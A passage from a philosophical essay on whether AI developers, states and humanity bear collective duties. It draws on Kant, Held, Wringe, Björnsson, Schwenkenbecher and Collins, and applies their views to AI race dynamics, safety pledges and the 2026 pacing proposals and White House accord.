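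Companies also differ from states in who coerces them. A state forced into a federation must obey outsiders, whereas a developer that a republic forces to test its models obeys a law that its employees and directors helped to make as citizens, together with everyone else whom the models might harm. The employees and directors lose some freedom in running the business, but they still govern themselves. The public had no vote on the developer's articles, so exempting the developer from the law would subject them to the decisions of a body in which they have no say.

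This second point is weaker under a dictatorship, where the company's employees did not help to make the law. Lovett and Riedener similarly think their account undermines the political obligations of people living under autocracies. But a bad government does not make a company a state. If a foreign power threatens a developer to make it hand over a model's weights, the developer's home state may have a complaint about interference in its affairs. That complaint would belong to the state, although the developer could still object that the threat is illegal.

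Kant does argue that some corporations should be protected from their own governments. He wants universities to have a degree of autonomy, and he denies that a ruler may dictate what a church believes. A developer might cite this if ministers tried to dictate its model's output on religion. But Kant defends the autonomy of universities because the public needs people who can examine claims freely, and that reason doesn't support a company that wants to avoid a safety test.

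### A mission that the company can change

Anthropic's constitution as a company is an example of how these ideas apply in practice. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

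In September 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic expected the trustees to take part in approving most changes to the arrangement. But because it considered the Trust experimental, it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

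Applying MacArthur's account to these terms is again an inference. The mission alone is an end, not a maxim. A board could cite the benefit of humanity as a reason to release a model early, so that people can use it, or to hold it back. A maxim would have to be more specific, for instance that the company delays a release whenever its safety tests are inadequate, even if a competitor gains customers. Kant thinks the moral quality of a maxim depends on which incentive the agent makes the condition of the other. A company may pursue profit only as far as its mission allows, or the reverse, and a legal duty to balance the two does not determine which. To find out, outsiders would have to look at decisions in which the safer choice was clearly more expensive.

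The mission can guide such a maxim despite the power to amend. People can also give up their principles, yet Kant holds them responsible for their maxims because they adopt them freely. If the stockholders used their supermajority in the agreed way, the company would have changed its own mind. The reason for the change would matter more than the procedure. If they removed the trustees' powers because the trustees' directors had delayed a profitable model, that would be good evidence that the company had been following its mission only as long as the stockholders accepted the cost. Replacing trustees who had stopped doing their job, however, would protect the mission. MacArthur's condition of openness also matters, since employees who joined for the mission need to know how large the supermajority must be and who holds the votes.

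Even a sincere maxim gives the public limited protection, because the agent that adopted it can replace it. The charter doesn't give outsiders much of a claim either. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the stated public benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance. To have a claim against the company, a neighbour or a foreign hospital would need a law or a contract that the company could not amend by itself.

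## The view that unorganised groups can have obligations

The best-known case in this debate comes from Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). Seven strangers are sitting apart in a subway car. Unlike a developer, they have no charter, board or way of reaching decisions. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor and beats and strangles him. The other five do nothing, and after five minutes the victim is dead. None of the five could have overpowered the attacker alone, but two or more of them together very probably could have, without serious injury.

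Held thought the five could be to blame together, because any reasonable person would have seen what to do. She also considered strangers who find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. They may be to blame for failing to form a group that could choose a method, even if they are not to blame for failing to carry out any particular one.

Her question was about blame, but we can also ask whether the passengers have a duty to rescue the victim while there is still time. No single passenger can have a duty to stop the attack, since none can do it alone. Giving each a duty to help if another does would not solve the problem, because if all five stay in their seats, the condition is never met and nobody breaks the duty. The victim would die even though every passenger had done what he had to do. This makes it attractive to say that the five have a duty together.

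Kant had described a much larger duty-bearer, the human race. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he writes that it has a unique kind of duty towards itself, to promote the highest good as a good common to all. People can approach this good only by uniting in a community under laws of virtue. This is not an external duty that a state could enforce, since forcing people into such a community would defeat its purpose. Kant admits that the duty is strange because, unlike other duties, it concerns something we cannot know to be in our power. He thinks it leads us to assume a higher being who combines the efforts of individuals, which are too weak on their own, but that each person must still act as if everything depended on him.

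Without the higher being, it is hard to say why this is a duty of the human race and not just a hope its members share. Later defenders of such duties have tried to explain how a group can have obligations even though it cannot make decisions.

### Who owes and who must respond

Bill Wringe's *Collective Obligations* argues that groups can have obligations and that these can explain what individuals owe. One objection is that an unorganised group, such as a carload of strangers, cannot take an obligation into account. Wringe's earlier article, *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), answers this by distinguishing the subject of an obligation, who owes something, from its addressees, who must be able to act on it. The two are usually the same, but they can differ. In a rough comparison that is not Wringe's own, a small child who inherits a house with a debt on it owes the money,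 but her guardian must make sure the bank is paid.

On this view, the five passengers are together obligated to carry out the rescue, and that obligation is directed at each of them. But a guardian has to act because the law gives her that role, and no law gives the passengers such a role. The natural explanation for why each passenger must act is that each is one of the people who could help. If that is why each has a duty, the group's obligation may be superfluous. Collins makes a similar point in her reply to critics of *Group Duties*, where she thinks the value of the outcome and the group's ability to produce it are together enough to explain why each member must do something.

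Wringe also appeals to the experience of people who stood by during an emergency, who tend to think afterwards that "we" failed. Collins replies that in the medical emergencies she has faced, she asked herself what each person should do. Neither report settles much, since people can describe the same experience either way. Wringe holds that group obligations supervene on individual ones, meaning that what groups owe cannot differ unless what individuals owe differs somewhere too. His dispute with Collins is therefore largely about whether group obligations explain individual ones or the reverse.

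The idea of an addressee matters more when the victim calls out for help. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, asks when a loosely structured group can respond to such a claim. He requires that the group be able to sympathise with the person, act on that sympathy, and judge its own conduct through feelings such as guilt. He argues that a group can do these things if its members exercise these capacities jointly, in a way that differs from how each might exercise them alone. Five passengers who look at one another in horror might meet these conditions, but it is less clear what would count as shared guilt among rival companies.

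### What caring enough would achieve

Björnsson (2014), in *Essentially Shared Obligations*, replaces the emergency with a slower problem. Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and have just learned that the boat solvent they dump in it is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop. If none of them will stop, none has an obligation to save the fish, because none can do so alone. If all three will stop, the fish would survive without any particular one of them stopping, so it is still unclear how she could have an obligation to save them. Yet the three together seem to have an obligation to save the fish.

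Björnsson ties obligation closely to blame. If the fish die, it is because at least two of the neighbours cared too little. He proposes, roughly, that people share an obligation to bring about an outcome when it would come about, in a normal way, if they cared as much as morality can demand of them. They need not act as a team. Each neighbour might stop polluting only to avoid contributing to the harm herself, expecting the fish to die anyway. The fish would survive, and Björnsson thinks the neighbours would have fulfilled their obligation. He thinks the same could hold even if each wrongly believed that she was the only polluter.

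The approach also helps to decide who belongs to the group. A fourth neighbour, Debra, has never polluted the lake. She could add a chemical that changes how the solvent kills the fish, but not whether it does. Because she cannot affect the outcome, she does not share the obligation.

In the hardest variation, each neighbour knows that the other two refuse to stop polluting, and that if she stopped alone, the sudden change would kill the fish sooner. Björnsson accepts that the three still share an obligation to save the fish, although none of them has a reason to stop and each may have a reason not to. These claims are consistent because the reasons depend on what the others will in fact do, whereas the obligation depends on what would happen if they all cared enough. The account may still frustrate someone who wants practical guidance.

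In *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, Björnsson (2019) argues that the most promising accounts ground a group's obligations in demands on individual agents. This later work makes clear that he is not positing an additional agent beyond the three neighbours. *On individual and shared obligations* defends what he calls the activist's perspective, that because together we can largely solve this problem with acceptable sacrifices, we have an obligation to do so.

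### Obligations that people hold jointly

Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, starts from an accident on a trail ride. Her friend Jane fell from her horse and was hurt. Another rider, Alice, caught Jane's horse and took charge of all three horses, while Schwenkenbecher looked after Jane, called an ambulance and went to meet it. Effective help required both riders, and Schwenkenbecher concludes that she and Alice held the obligation to help jointly, and that each also had an individual obligation to do her share.

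On her account, people hold a duty jointly when each has reason to think that acting together is the best option, to count it among their own options and to take steps towards it. They usually have such reason when cooperating is normal in the situation, or when the others show some willingness to cooperate. They need not talk if the best combination of actions is obvious. So she would probably deny that polluters share an obligation when each reasonably believes they are the only one polluting, whereas Björnsson thinks they can share one.

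Schwenkenbecher also recommends reasoning as "we" rather than as "I". A rider who does this starts with the best thing that she and Alice could do together and works out her own part from that, instead of predicting what Alice will do and choosing her own best response.

### Why Collins denies that unorganised groups have duties

Collins grants that the passengers can stop the attacker together. But she thinks much of the debate has wrongly focused on this ability, because many things have abilities and no duties. According to *Precis of Group Duties*, her main argument is that unorganised groups cannot bear duties because they cannot make decisions.

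Collins supports the premise that a duty-bearer must be able to make decisions by appealing to moral worth. An agent that fulfils a duty, rather than merely behaving as the duty requires, earns moral credit. It earns this credit only if it acted for the reasons that make the act right, and acting for reasons involves a decision. Since a duty-bearer must be able to fulfil at least one duty, it must be able to decide. A trained dog can be reliably gentle with children, and a table can stand where nobody will trip over it, but neither has a duty.

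Björnsson argued against the link between credit and decision using the example of a woman who finds a wallet on the seat next to her and never considers stealing it. She seems to deserve credit for leaving it alone, although she made no decision. Collins answers that if her honesty goes back to earlier decisions about what kind of person to be, she earned the credit then. If not, people may admire her but have no ground for moral praise. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a naturally honest person deserves praise too. Collins accepts that the premise is an inference to the best explanation and so is not conclusive.

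A bearer can meet the external duties that Kant describes from any motive, so an appeal to moral worth also looks out of place for them. This does not show that the passengers have a duty, though, because even an external duty needs a bearer that can choose whether to comply, and the five strangers have no way of choosing as a group.

Olle Blomberg suggests that a group may have a duty if each member can deliberate from the group's point of view about what the group should do. Collins replies that she could deliberate from her dog's point of view, and the dog would not acquire a duty. The comparison is a little unfair, since the dog takes no part in the deliberation, while the group's members would all be deliberating about themselves. But Collins is right that five people who each ask "what should we do?" have not yet made a decision as a group.

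Schwenkenbecher objects that Collins attaches too much importance to small differences. On Collins's account, she argues, two strangers who exchange a worried glance on a beach become a coalition, and if one starts giving instructions and the other follows, they become a collective with a duty of its own. Collins answers that a few words do not by themselves meet her conditions for a collective. Even so, little separates a coalition from a collective in an emergency. The distinction is clearer among companies, which rarely bind themselves to a common procedure by accident.

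### Coordination duties

Collins would reinterpret "the passengers must stop him" as saying that each passenger has a coordination duty, which includes doing what one reasonably can to convince the others that one will act if they do. In the subway car, that might mean standing up, catching someone's eye or shouting "take his arm". A passenger can do these things whether or not anyone else moves, so if all five stay in their seats, all five have failed in their duty. This removes the problem with the conditional duty.

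The reinterpretation makes the victim's complaint harder to describe. His complaint is presumably that the passengers let him die, and it would be odd if the wrong consisted of five separate failures to signal. Collins can say that each failure was serious because a life depended on signalling. Still, Wringe and Björnsson can describe the complaint more directly.

The members of a coalition openly share a goal, so when they have coordination duties, each may presume that the others will do their part in the best plan for reaching that goal. Collins calls this coalition-reasoning. The members of a combination are not entitled to that presumption, so each has to reason as "I" from evidence of what the others will do. *The Tripartite Model* explains that coordination duties are therefore more likely to succeed in a coalition, other things being equal.

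### An example with two standards

Suppose two developers must each choose between standards A and B for reporting dangerous faults in their models. They have to choose at the same time, without talking. The numbers measure how well the public is protected, which is all either developer cares about here.

| | Second developer chooses A | Second developer chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First developer chooses A | 10 | 0 |
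| First developer chooses B | 0 | 6 |

Game theorists call this kind of situation Hi-Lo. The usual theory does not establish that both developers should choose A, even though that seems obvious. Let *p* be the chance that the other developer chooses A. For a developer that reasons alone, choosing A is worth 10*p* on average and choosing B is worth 6(1 − *p*). A is better only if 10*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.375. If the developer puts the chance at 0.3, A is worth 3 and B is worth 4.2, so it chooses B. If it has no idea and settles on 0.5, it chooses A.

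So reasoning individually often gives the right answer. But *p* is hard to estimate, because the other developer is trying to predict the first one in the same way. If each expects the other to choose B, each does best by choosing B, and they end up with 6 although both would prefer 10. A developer that reasons as "we" doesn't need to make this prediction. It compares the combinations of choices, sees that 10 is the highest value, and chooses A.

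That is only a good idea if the other developer is likely to do the same. Let *q* be the chance that it also reasons as "we". If it would otherwise choose B, choosing A is better only when *q* exceeds 0.375. If it would otherwise still choose A one time in five, *q* needs to exceed only about 0.22. A developer that reasons as "we" therefore still needs assurance, but the assurance can be easier to find. The developer needs only evidence that the other side sees the same table and is willing to cooperate, and does not have to predict a choice that depends on a prediction of its own.

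This kind of reasoning is therefore justified when both developers can see that the same combination is best and each has some sign that the other is willing, such as a common practice or a record of cooperation. It is not justified if the other developer has already built its systems around B, since choosing A would then achieve nothing. The example also does not show how to reason when the parties' interests conflict, because developers who would each profit from ignoring a standard that the other follows are no longer playing Hi-Lo.

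Coalition-reasoning also leads to A. The developers know that they share a goal and that both choosing A is the best way to reach it, so each presumes that the other will choose A. Blomberg objects that the shared goal is no evidence that the other developer will choose A, because it has reason to do so only if it expects the first to choose A too. Collins responds that the presumption rests on their common belief about which combination is best, and that her premise is no more mysterious than a shift to the group's perspective. Blomberg's objection has force, since knowing which plan is best does not show that anyone will follow it. But someone who reasons as "we" faces a similar problem, because the other side may not be reasoning that way.

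### Duties to form a group

Signals and presumptions are sometimes not enough. If ten developers have to agree on how to test models, who pays and what happens after a failed test, they may need a body that can decide these questions. In such cases, people can have what Collins, in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, calls collectivisation duties, which require each of them to take steps towards forming a structured group.

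Nobody can form a group alone, so each person's duty is only to take steps towards forming one, such as offering to join, proposing rules or hosting a meeting. This duty applies only if the new group would produce the outcome and no other group would do so better. Once the group exists, it can have a duty of its own, and its founders acquire membership duties. Until then, the group has no duty, because Collins holds that people who could become able to decide as a group cannot yet do so. The trail riders did not need to form a group. Collins stresses that responding to one another is often enough, and she calls the duties in such cases responsiveness duties.

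Collectivisation duties reach their limit when everyone takes the steps towards forming a group and no group results. The ten developers may all be sincere and still disagree about who should lead, or a law may forbid the arrangement they want. In that case no individual has failed in a collectivisation duty, and no group exists that could have failed. The developers still have a duty to respond to one another as well as possible, perhaps in smaller groups, and to try again if circumstances change. Someone who believes that the public has a claim to safe testing will find this unsatisfying, but Collins's opponents are not much better off. If the developers cannot provide safe testing together, even when each cares enough, then the principle that ought implies can also rules out a shared obligation.

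Wringe worries that, on Collins's view, a member can escape its membership duties just by withdrawing its commitment to the group's procedure. Collins concedes that those duties would end, but thinks others may replace them, such as a duty to rejoin or to press the group from outside. A developer that left a safety pact the day before an awkward vote could therefore still have duties nearly as demanding as the ones it escaped.

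### The frontier developers

Suppose the desired outcome is that no widely available model gives instructions for making a biological weapon. Wringe could say that the frontier developers owe this together and that the obligation is addressed to each company. On Björnsson's account, they share the obligation if their caring enough would bring the outcome about, even if they never speak to one another. A company that makes only chess programs would be outside the group, like Debra. Schwenkenbecher would ask whether each developer has reason to think that joint action is its best option. On Collins's view, the developers have no duty together unless they set up a procedure, but each has coordination duties.

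When all the developers are willing and can see what would work, the four philosophers differ mostly in how they describe the situation. On all four views, each developer should adopt the effective safeguard, tell the others, and help settle whatever still needs agreement.

The advice may differ when the others refuse. In the lake case, Björnsson allows that a willing neighbour may have no reason to contribute while still sharing the obligation. The same could hold for a developer whose safeguard would be useless without the others'. Collins thinks such a developer should still make its willingness known, at least if doing so requires no sacrifice, because the others would then know that the failure was theirs alone. She leaves open whether the duty remains if signalling requires any sacrifice.

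Collins's and Schwenkenbecher's advice may also differ when companies share a goal unrelated to safety. For example, the two developers in the example above might openly want the AI market to grow, and standard B might be better for sales. Collins would have each developer presume that the other will keep pursuing sales, and then do what is best for safety on that assumption. This means choosing B, unless one can first persuade the other to change. Schwenkenbecher thinks the presumption holds only if there is reason to believe that the other has not adjusted its goals. If A is obviously safer and each developer has shown concern about safety, she would have both choose A.

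Collins agrees that in the trail-ride case a glance is enough to show that Alice no longer cares about finishing the ride. Collins defends the more cautious presumption for large problems such as climate change, where many people plainly continue to live as before. For companies under commercial pressure, the cautious presumption seems the better default, though one clear public commitment by the other developer could overturn it.

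### Humanity

Humanity, as in "Humanity must keep advanced AI under control", is much harder to treat as a bearer of duties. Wringe is the most willing to do so, since he developed his distinction between subjects and addressees for obligations that fall on everyone. For Björnsson, much depends on who could influence the outcome. A farmer without a vote or an internet connection may have no more influence over AI than Debra has over the fish, so the obligation might belong to a smaller group. Schwenkenbecher's conditions also exclude people who cannot know about the problem or about what people could do together to address it.

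For Collins, humanity is a combination. Its members can have coordination duties, but they must reason as "I", because nobody can presume that eight billion people share a goal. These duties can require very little. In another of Björnsson's examples, the passengers on a ferry keep it from capsizing by sitting quietly after a day's work, without thinking about it. Collins says they perform their coordination duties but do not fulfil them, because they decided nothing. Similarly, most people do their part in preventing dangerous AI from being built by never trying to build it.

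People with more influence have to do more, much of it through existing groups. A voter or an official, for example, can press a state to regulate developers and negotiate with other states. On Wringe's view, the person's duty to do this could derive from an obligation of humanity, whereas Collins would derive it from the person's coordination duty or from a duty of the state. Both views would call for the same action, such as writing to a minister.

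## What a developer or state owes when the others do not do their part

Suppose five developers should each spend six months testing their safeguards before training stronger models, and three refuse. The other two may think they now owe nothing, since a delay at two companies would not protect anyone. They may still owe the six months, or more to make up for the others. Or they may owe only a serious attempt to get all five to agree.

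Philosophers usually discuss this question with examples of aid or rescue, in which one person can do another's share. If three of five donors refuse to pay for a well, the other two can pay for all of it. But if five developers should each delay for six months and three refuse, the other two cannot make up for it by delaying for fifteen months each, because the three can still go ahead. The willing developers can take over only work that the others leave undone, such as by doing and publishing the safety research that their competitors neglect, or by paying for tests that anyone can use.

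### Fair shares and slack

The political philosopher David Miller argues in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) that people who have done their fair share of a joint task have done what justice requires of them. If others default, the shortfall is the defaulters' responsibility. Those who complied may have humanitarian reasons to do more, but nobody can demand it of them as a matter of justice. Anja Karnein defends a duty to take up the slack in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). She argues that fairness is a matter between the people who share the duty, so the people in need should not suffer when one of their helpers behaves unfairly.

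Suppose two hikers find two injured climbers. Each hiker could bring one climber down before dark, but one hiker walks off. The other brings the first climber down and has time for a second trip. David Miller thinks she has a strong reason to go back, but that if she does not, the second climber can complain of injustice only against the hiker who left. Karnein thinks he can also complain of injustice against her, and that she has her own complaint against the hiker who left. Karnein's answer seems better here, because the climber's need for help does not depend on how many hikers passed. It is less convincing when the extra burden keeps growing. Always making up for others also teaches them that they can safely do less. If a developer tested its competitors' models for free, they might do less testing themselves.

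The hikers did not injure the climbers, whereas developers build the systems that create the danger. Each developer has its own duty not to harm people, which is not a share of a larger task. If a company's model would by itself help someone build a weapon, the company must hold it back whatever its competitors release, just as a factory may not poison one well because its neighbour is poisoning another. Fair shares matter more when the danger comes from competition among developers as a whole, for instance because models improve faster than anyone learns to test them. One company's contribution to that danger may be small, and it can reasonably ask what it owes if the others carry on.

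### The excuse that others are unwilling

Robert Goodin examines this excuse in *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?* (2012). Suppose a swimmer is drowning and the rescue boat needs two rowers. Ann and Ben each refuse to row because the other will not. If each one's unwillingness excuses the other, neither is at fault when the swimmer drowns. Goodin's answer, roughly, is that only someone who would do their part if the others did theirs can use the excuse.

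A developer therefore cannot use its competitors' haste as an excuse if it would have hurried anyway. To show that it would not have, it has to state conditions for slowing down that the others could meet and that someone could check. It would probably never have to keep a promise to slow down once every company in the world has done so. If each developer makes slowing down conditional on the others, they can all end up waiting, as in the subway car, so one of them has to signal first that it is willing, as Collins's coordination duties require.

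### Is restraint by one developer useless?

If one developer's restraint achieves nothing, Goodin's conditional duty seems to be the only duty that developer has left. Whether restraint achieves anything depends on how competitors respond, which several economic models address.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies have weaker incentives to make AI safe than to make most other products safe. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on third parties, as when a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. Testing also takes time, and delay hurts a company if the first to market gains a lasting advantage. The paper concedes that the advantage may not last, since latecomers can learn from the leader's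 research. So a company may hurry even if it would prefer that everyone be careful, because it expects the others to hurry.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that exploits the others' care, and a large shared loss if everyone rushes. An invented example shows how these factors interact, using numbers for the value of each outcome to company A.

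| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Company A rushes | 6 | 3 |

Let *p* be the chance that B is careful. On average, care is worth 8*p* to A and rushing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so care is better if *p* is above 0.6. If being careful alone were worth 2 to A instead of 0, care would be better if *p* were above one third. But if rushing while B is careful were worth 9 to A instead of 6, rushing would be better however likely B was to be careful.

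Companies can change some of the conditions that make it in their interest to rush. Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research, more outside oversight and stronger incentives to keep to standards. A company that rushes because of present conditions may therefore have failed earlier, by not helping to change them when it could.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

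In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and a losing firm's is −60. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, although all of them would be better off with the payoff of 0 they would get if nobody built AGI.

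This explains a firm's conduct without excusing it. The calculation includes the prize the firm could win but leaves out third parties, who face the 60% risk whoever wins. In the model, an extra competitor also makes the race more dangerous, so a firm that joins because the race is happening anyway makes it worse for everyone else.

The model also suggests, according to UChicago Harris, that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Presumably a slower rival makes speed less urgent. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices can help in some environments, and their result is theoretical, not based on observations of how AI companies behave.

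*The Suicide Region* (2025) has a bleaker model, in which the race stops only if firms themselves have to bear the losses from ruin. On that account, a pledge by one firm would change little, and a willing developer should put its effort into getting a law that makes developers bear those losses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, leaves society less time to adapt, and makes opponents more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than people think. If that is right, a party that holds back is not making a sacrifice and does not need the others to agree first.

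Restraint could still do more harm than good if the careful developer fell behind and reckless ones then built the most capable models. This is the most serious reason for a careful company to stay in the race, but it assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals and that it would lose its influence if it lost the lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes to improve the industry by showing that responsible practices are possible, so that customers and job applicants come to demand them from other companies. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can do this from second place, as Amodei admits.

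In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that agreement is as hard as people suppose. She observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all say AI endangers humanity while they compete to build it, and she asks whether a pause would really not happen if the four of them decided on it together. She thinks that such wealthy and capable people could probably win over whoever else they needed and work out how to check compliance, and she asks what exactly would stop them from talking to China's leader. Her post consists mostly of questions and does not show that an attempt would succeed, but it makes the impossibility of agreement harder to use as an excuse. Someone who says that agreement is impossible should be able to describe how they tried to get it.

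### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires further safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which Anthropic can produce on its own.

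Goodin's "I will if you will" depends on whether the others are willing, whereas the condition about a lead depends on how far behind they are. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead does so when it has the least to lose by pausing. Anthropic could reply that pausing without a lead would let another developer move ahead. But if two companies with equally good models both followed this rule, neither would have to pause, however willing the other was.

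In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they signed as individuals, and the letter commits no company to anything.

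Any duty the letter assigns falls on the US government. The signatories did something like what Collins's collectivisation duties require, by taking a step towards a body that could decide. Their comments suggest they would disagree about its form. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.

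Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which he published on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

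Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, could speak to staff directly, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

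The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. Amodei also set a condition, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. So Anthropic promised to let others monitor it and proposed that everyone slow down. Infobae objects that being monitored is not the same as slowing down. That is true, but evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about commitments depends on such promises being believable. Evaluators could also help anyone who wants to know whether the condition in an "I will if you will" commitment has been met.

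OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. His pledge commits OpenAI only to the first step. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly does not treat this as support for any particular policy. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

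The companies made these pledges to the public at large, so it is unclear who could complain if one of them broke its pledge. There are already two grounds for complaint. thezvi writes that the developers have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may find it hard to publish bad news about its client. Competitors' secrecy excuses neither shortfall, since Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on what competitors do.

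In a second essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. According to thezvi, he also promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. That promise comes closer to the duty not to harm people, because it does not depend on having a lead over rivals. thezvi asks how Anthropic would know when to stop. Outsiders could hardly show that the company had broken the promise without a test they could apply themselves.

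### Restraint that hurts competitors

Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to require them of everyone. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) suggests that the motive is commercial. It calls this a classic way of raising rivals' costs, since a burden that a company has already accepted becomes an advantage when the law extends it to others. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, likewise objected to rules written by a few companies with the same commercial interests.

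Amodei says he wants regulation because it also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily. UChicago Harris suggests that a firm may want common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety, a motive that lies between altruism and a plot. Any of these motives would lead to the same public statements, so we cannot tell from them which is at work.

A company's motive matters less to the question of duty than the content of the rules. Like Kant's merchant, a company can do what it owes for a selfish reason. Each company's fair share should depend partly on how much danger it creates. A permanent team of evaluators that Anthropic can easily afford might ruin a small firm whose models are far less capable, so a developer that lobbies for identical burdens is asking others to do more than their share.

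### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what each company is to have:

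- internal controls on what its models can do and on whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the controls

The reported terms do not make one company's duties depend on whether another complies, so the accord goes beyond "I will if you will". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it contains no promise to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding". On Collins and Lawford-Smith's account of promises, it morally binds a company only if that company's own procedures authorised the person who signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. They made no promise, though they can have the same duties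 for other reasons.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own standard and claim to have met it. If one chose a lax auditor, the others would have reason to complain, because its cheaper tests would put pressure on them to make theirs cheaper too.

Like most developers' safety policies, the accord also concentrates on what each company does internally. It does much less to prepare the companies for an accident that none of them can contain alone. Each company would pay for its own preparations but everyone would benefit, so all of them have a reason to prepare too little. In nuclear safety and pandemic planning, organisations agree on protocols before an emergency. Developers could likewise tell one another in advance what they would do after a particular warning and how they would decide.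 A single company can start by sharing its own plan, and it loses little if the others are slow to reply.

### Does competition law excuse the developers?

An agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effects, including bare agreements to restrict output, and that a good motive is unlikely to make them legal. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The firm thinks a court could see a promise to slow development together as a restriction of output, but would view joint investment in safety research quite differently if each company set its own timetable.

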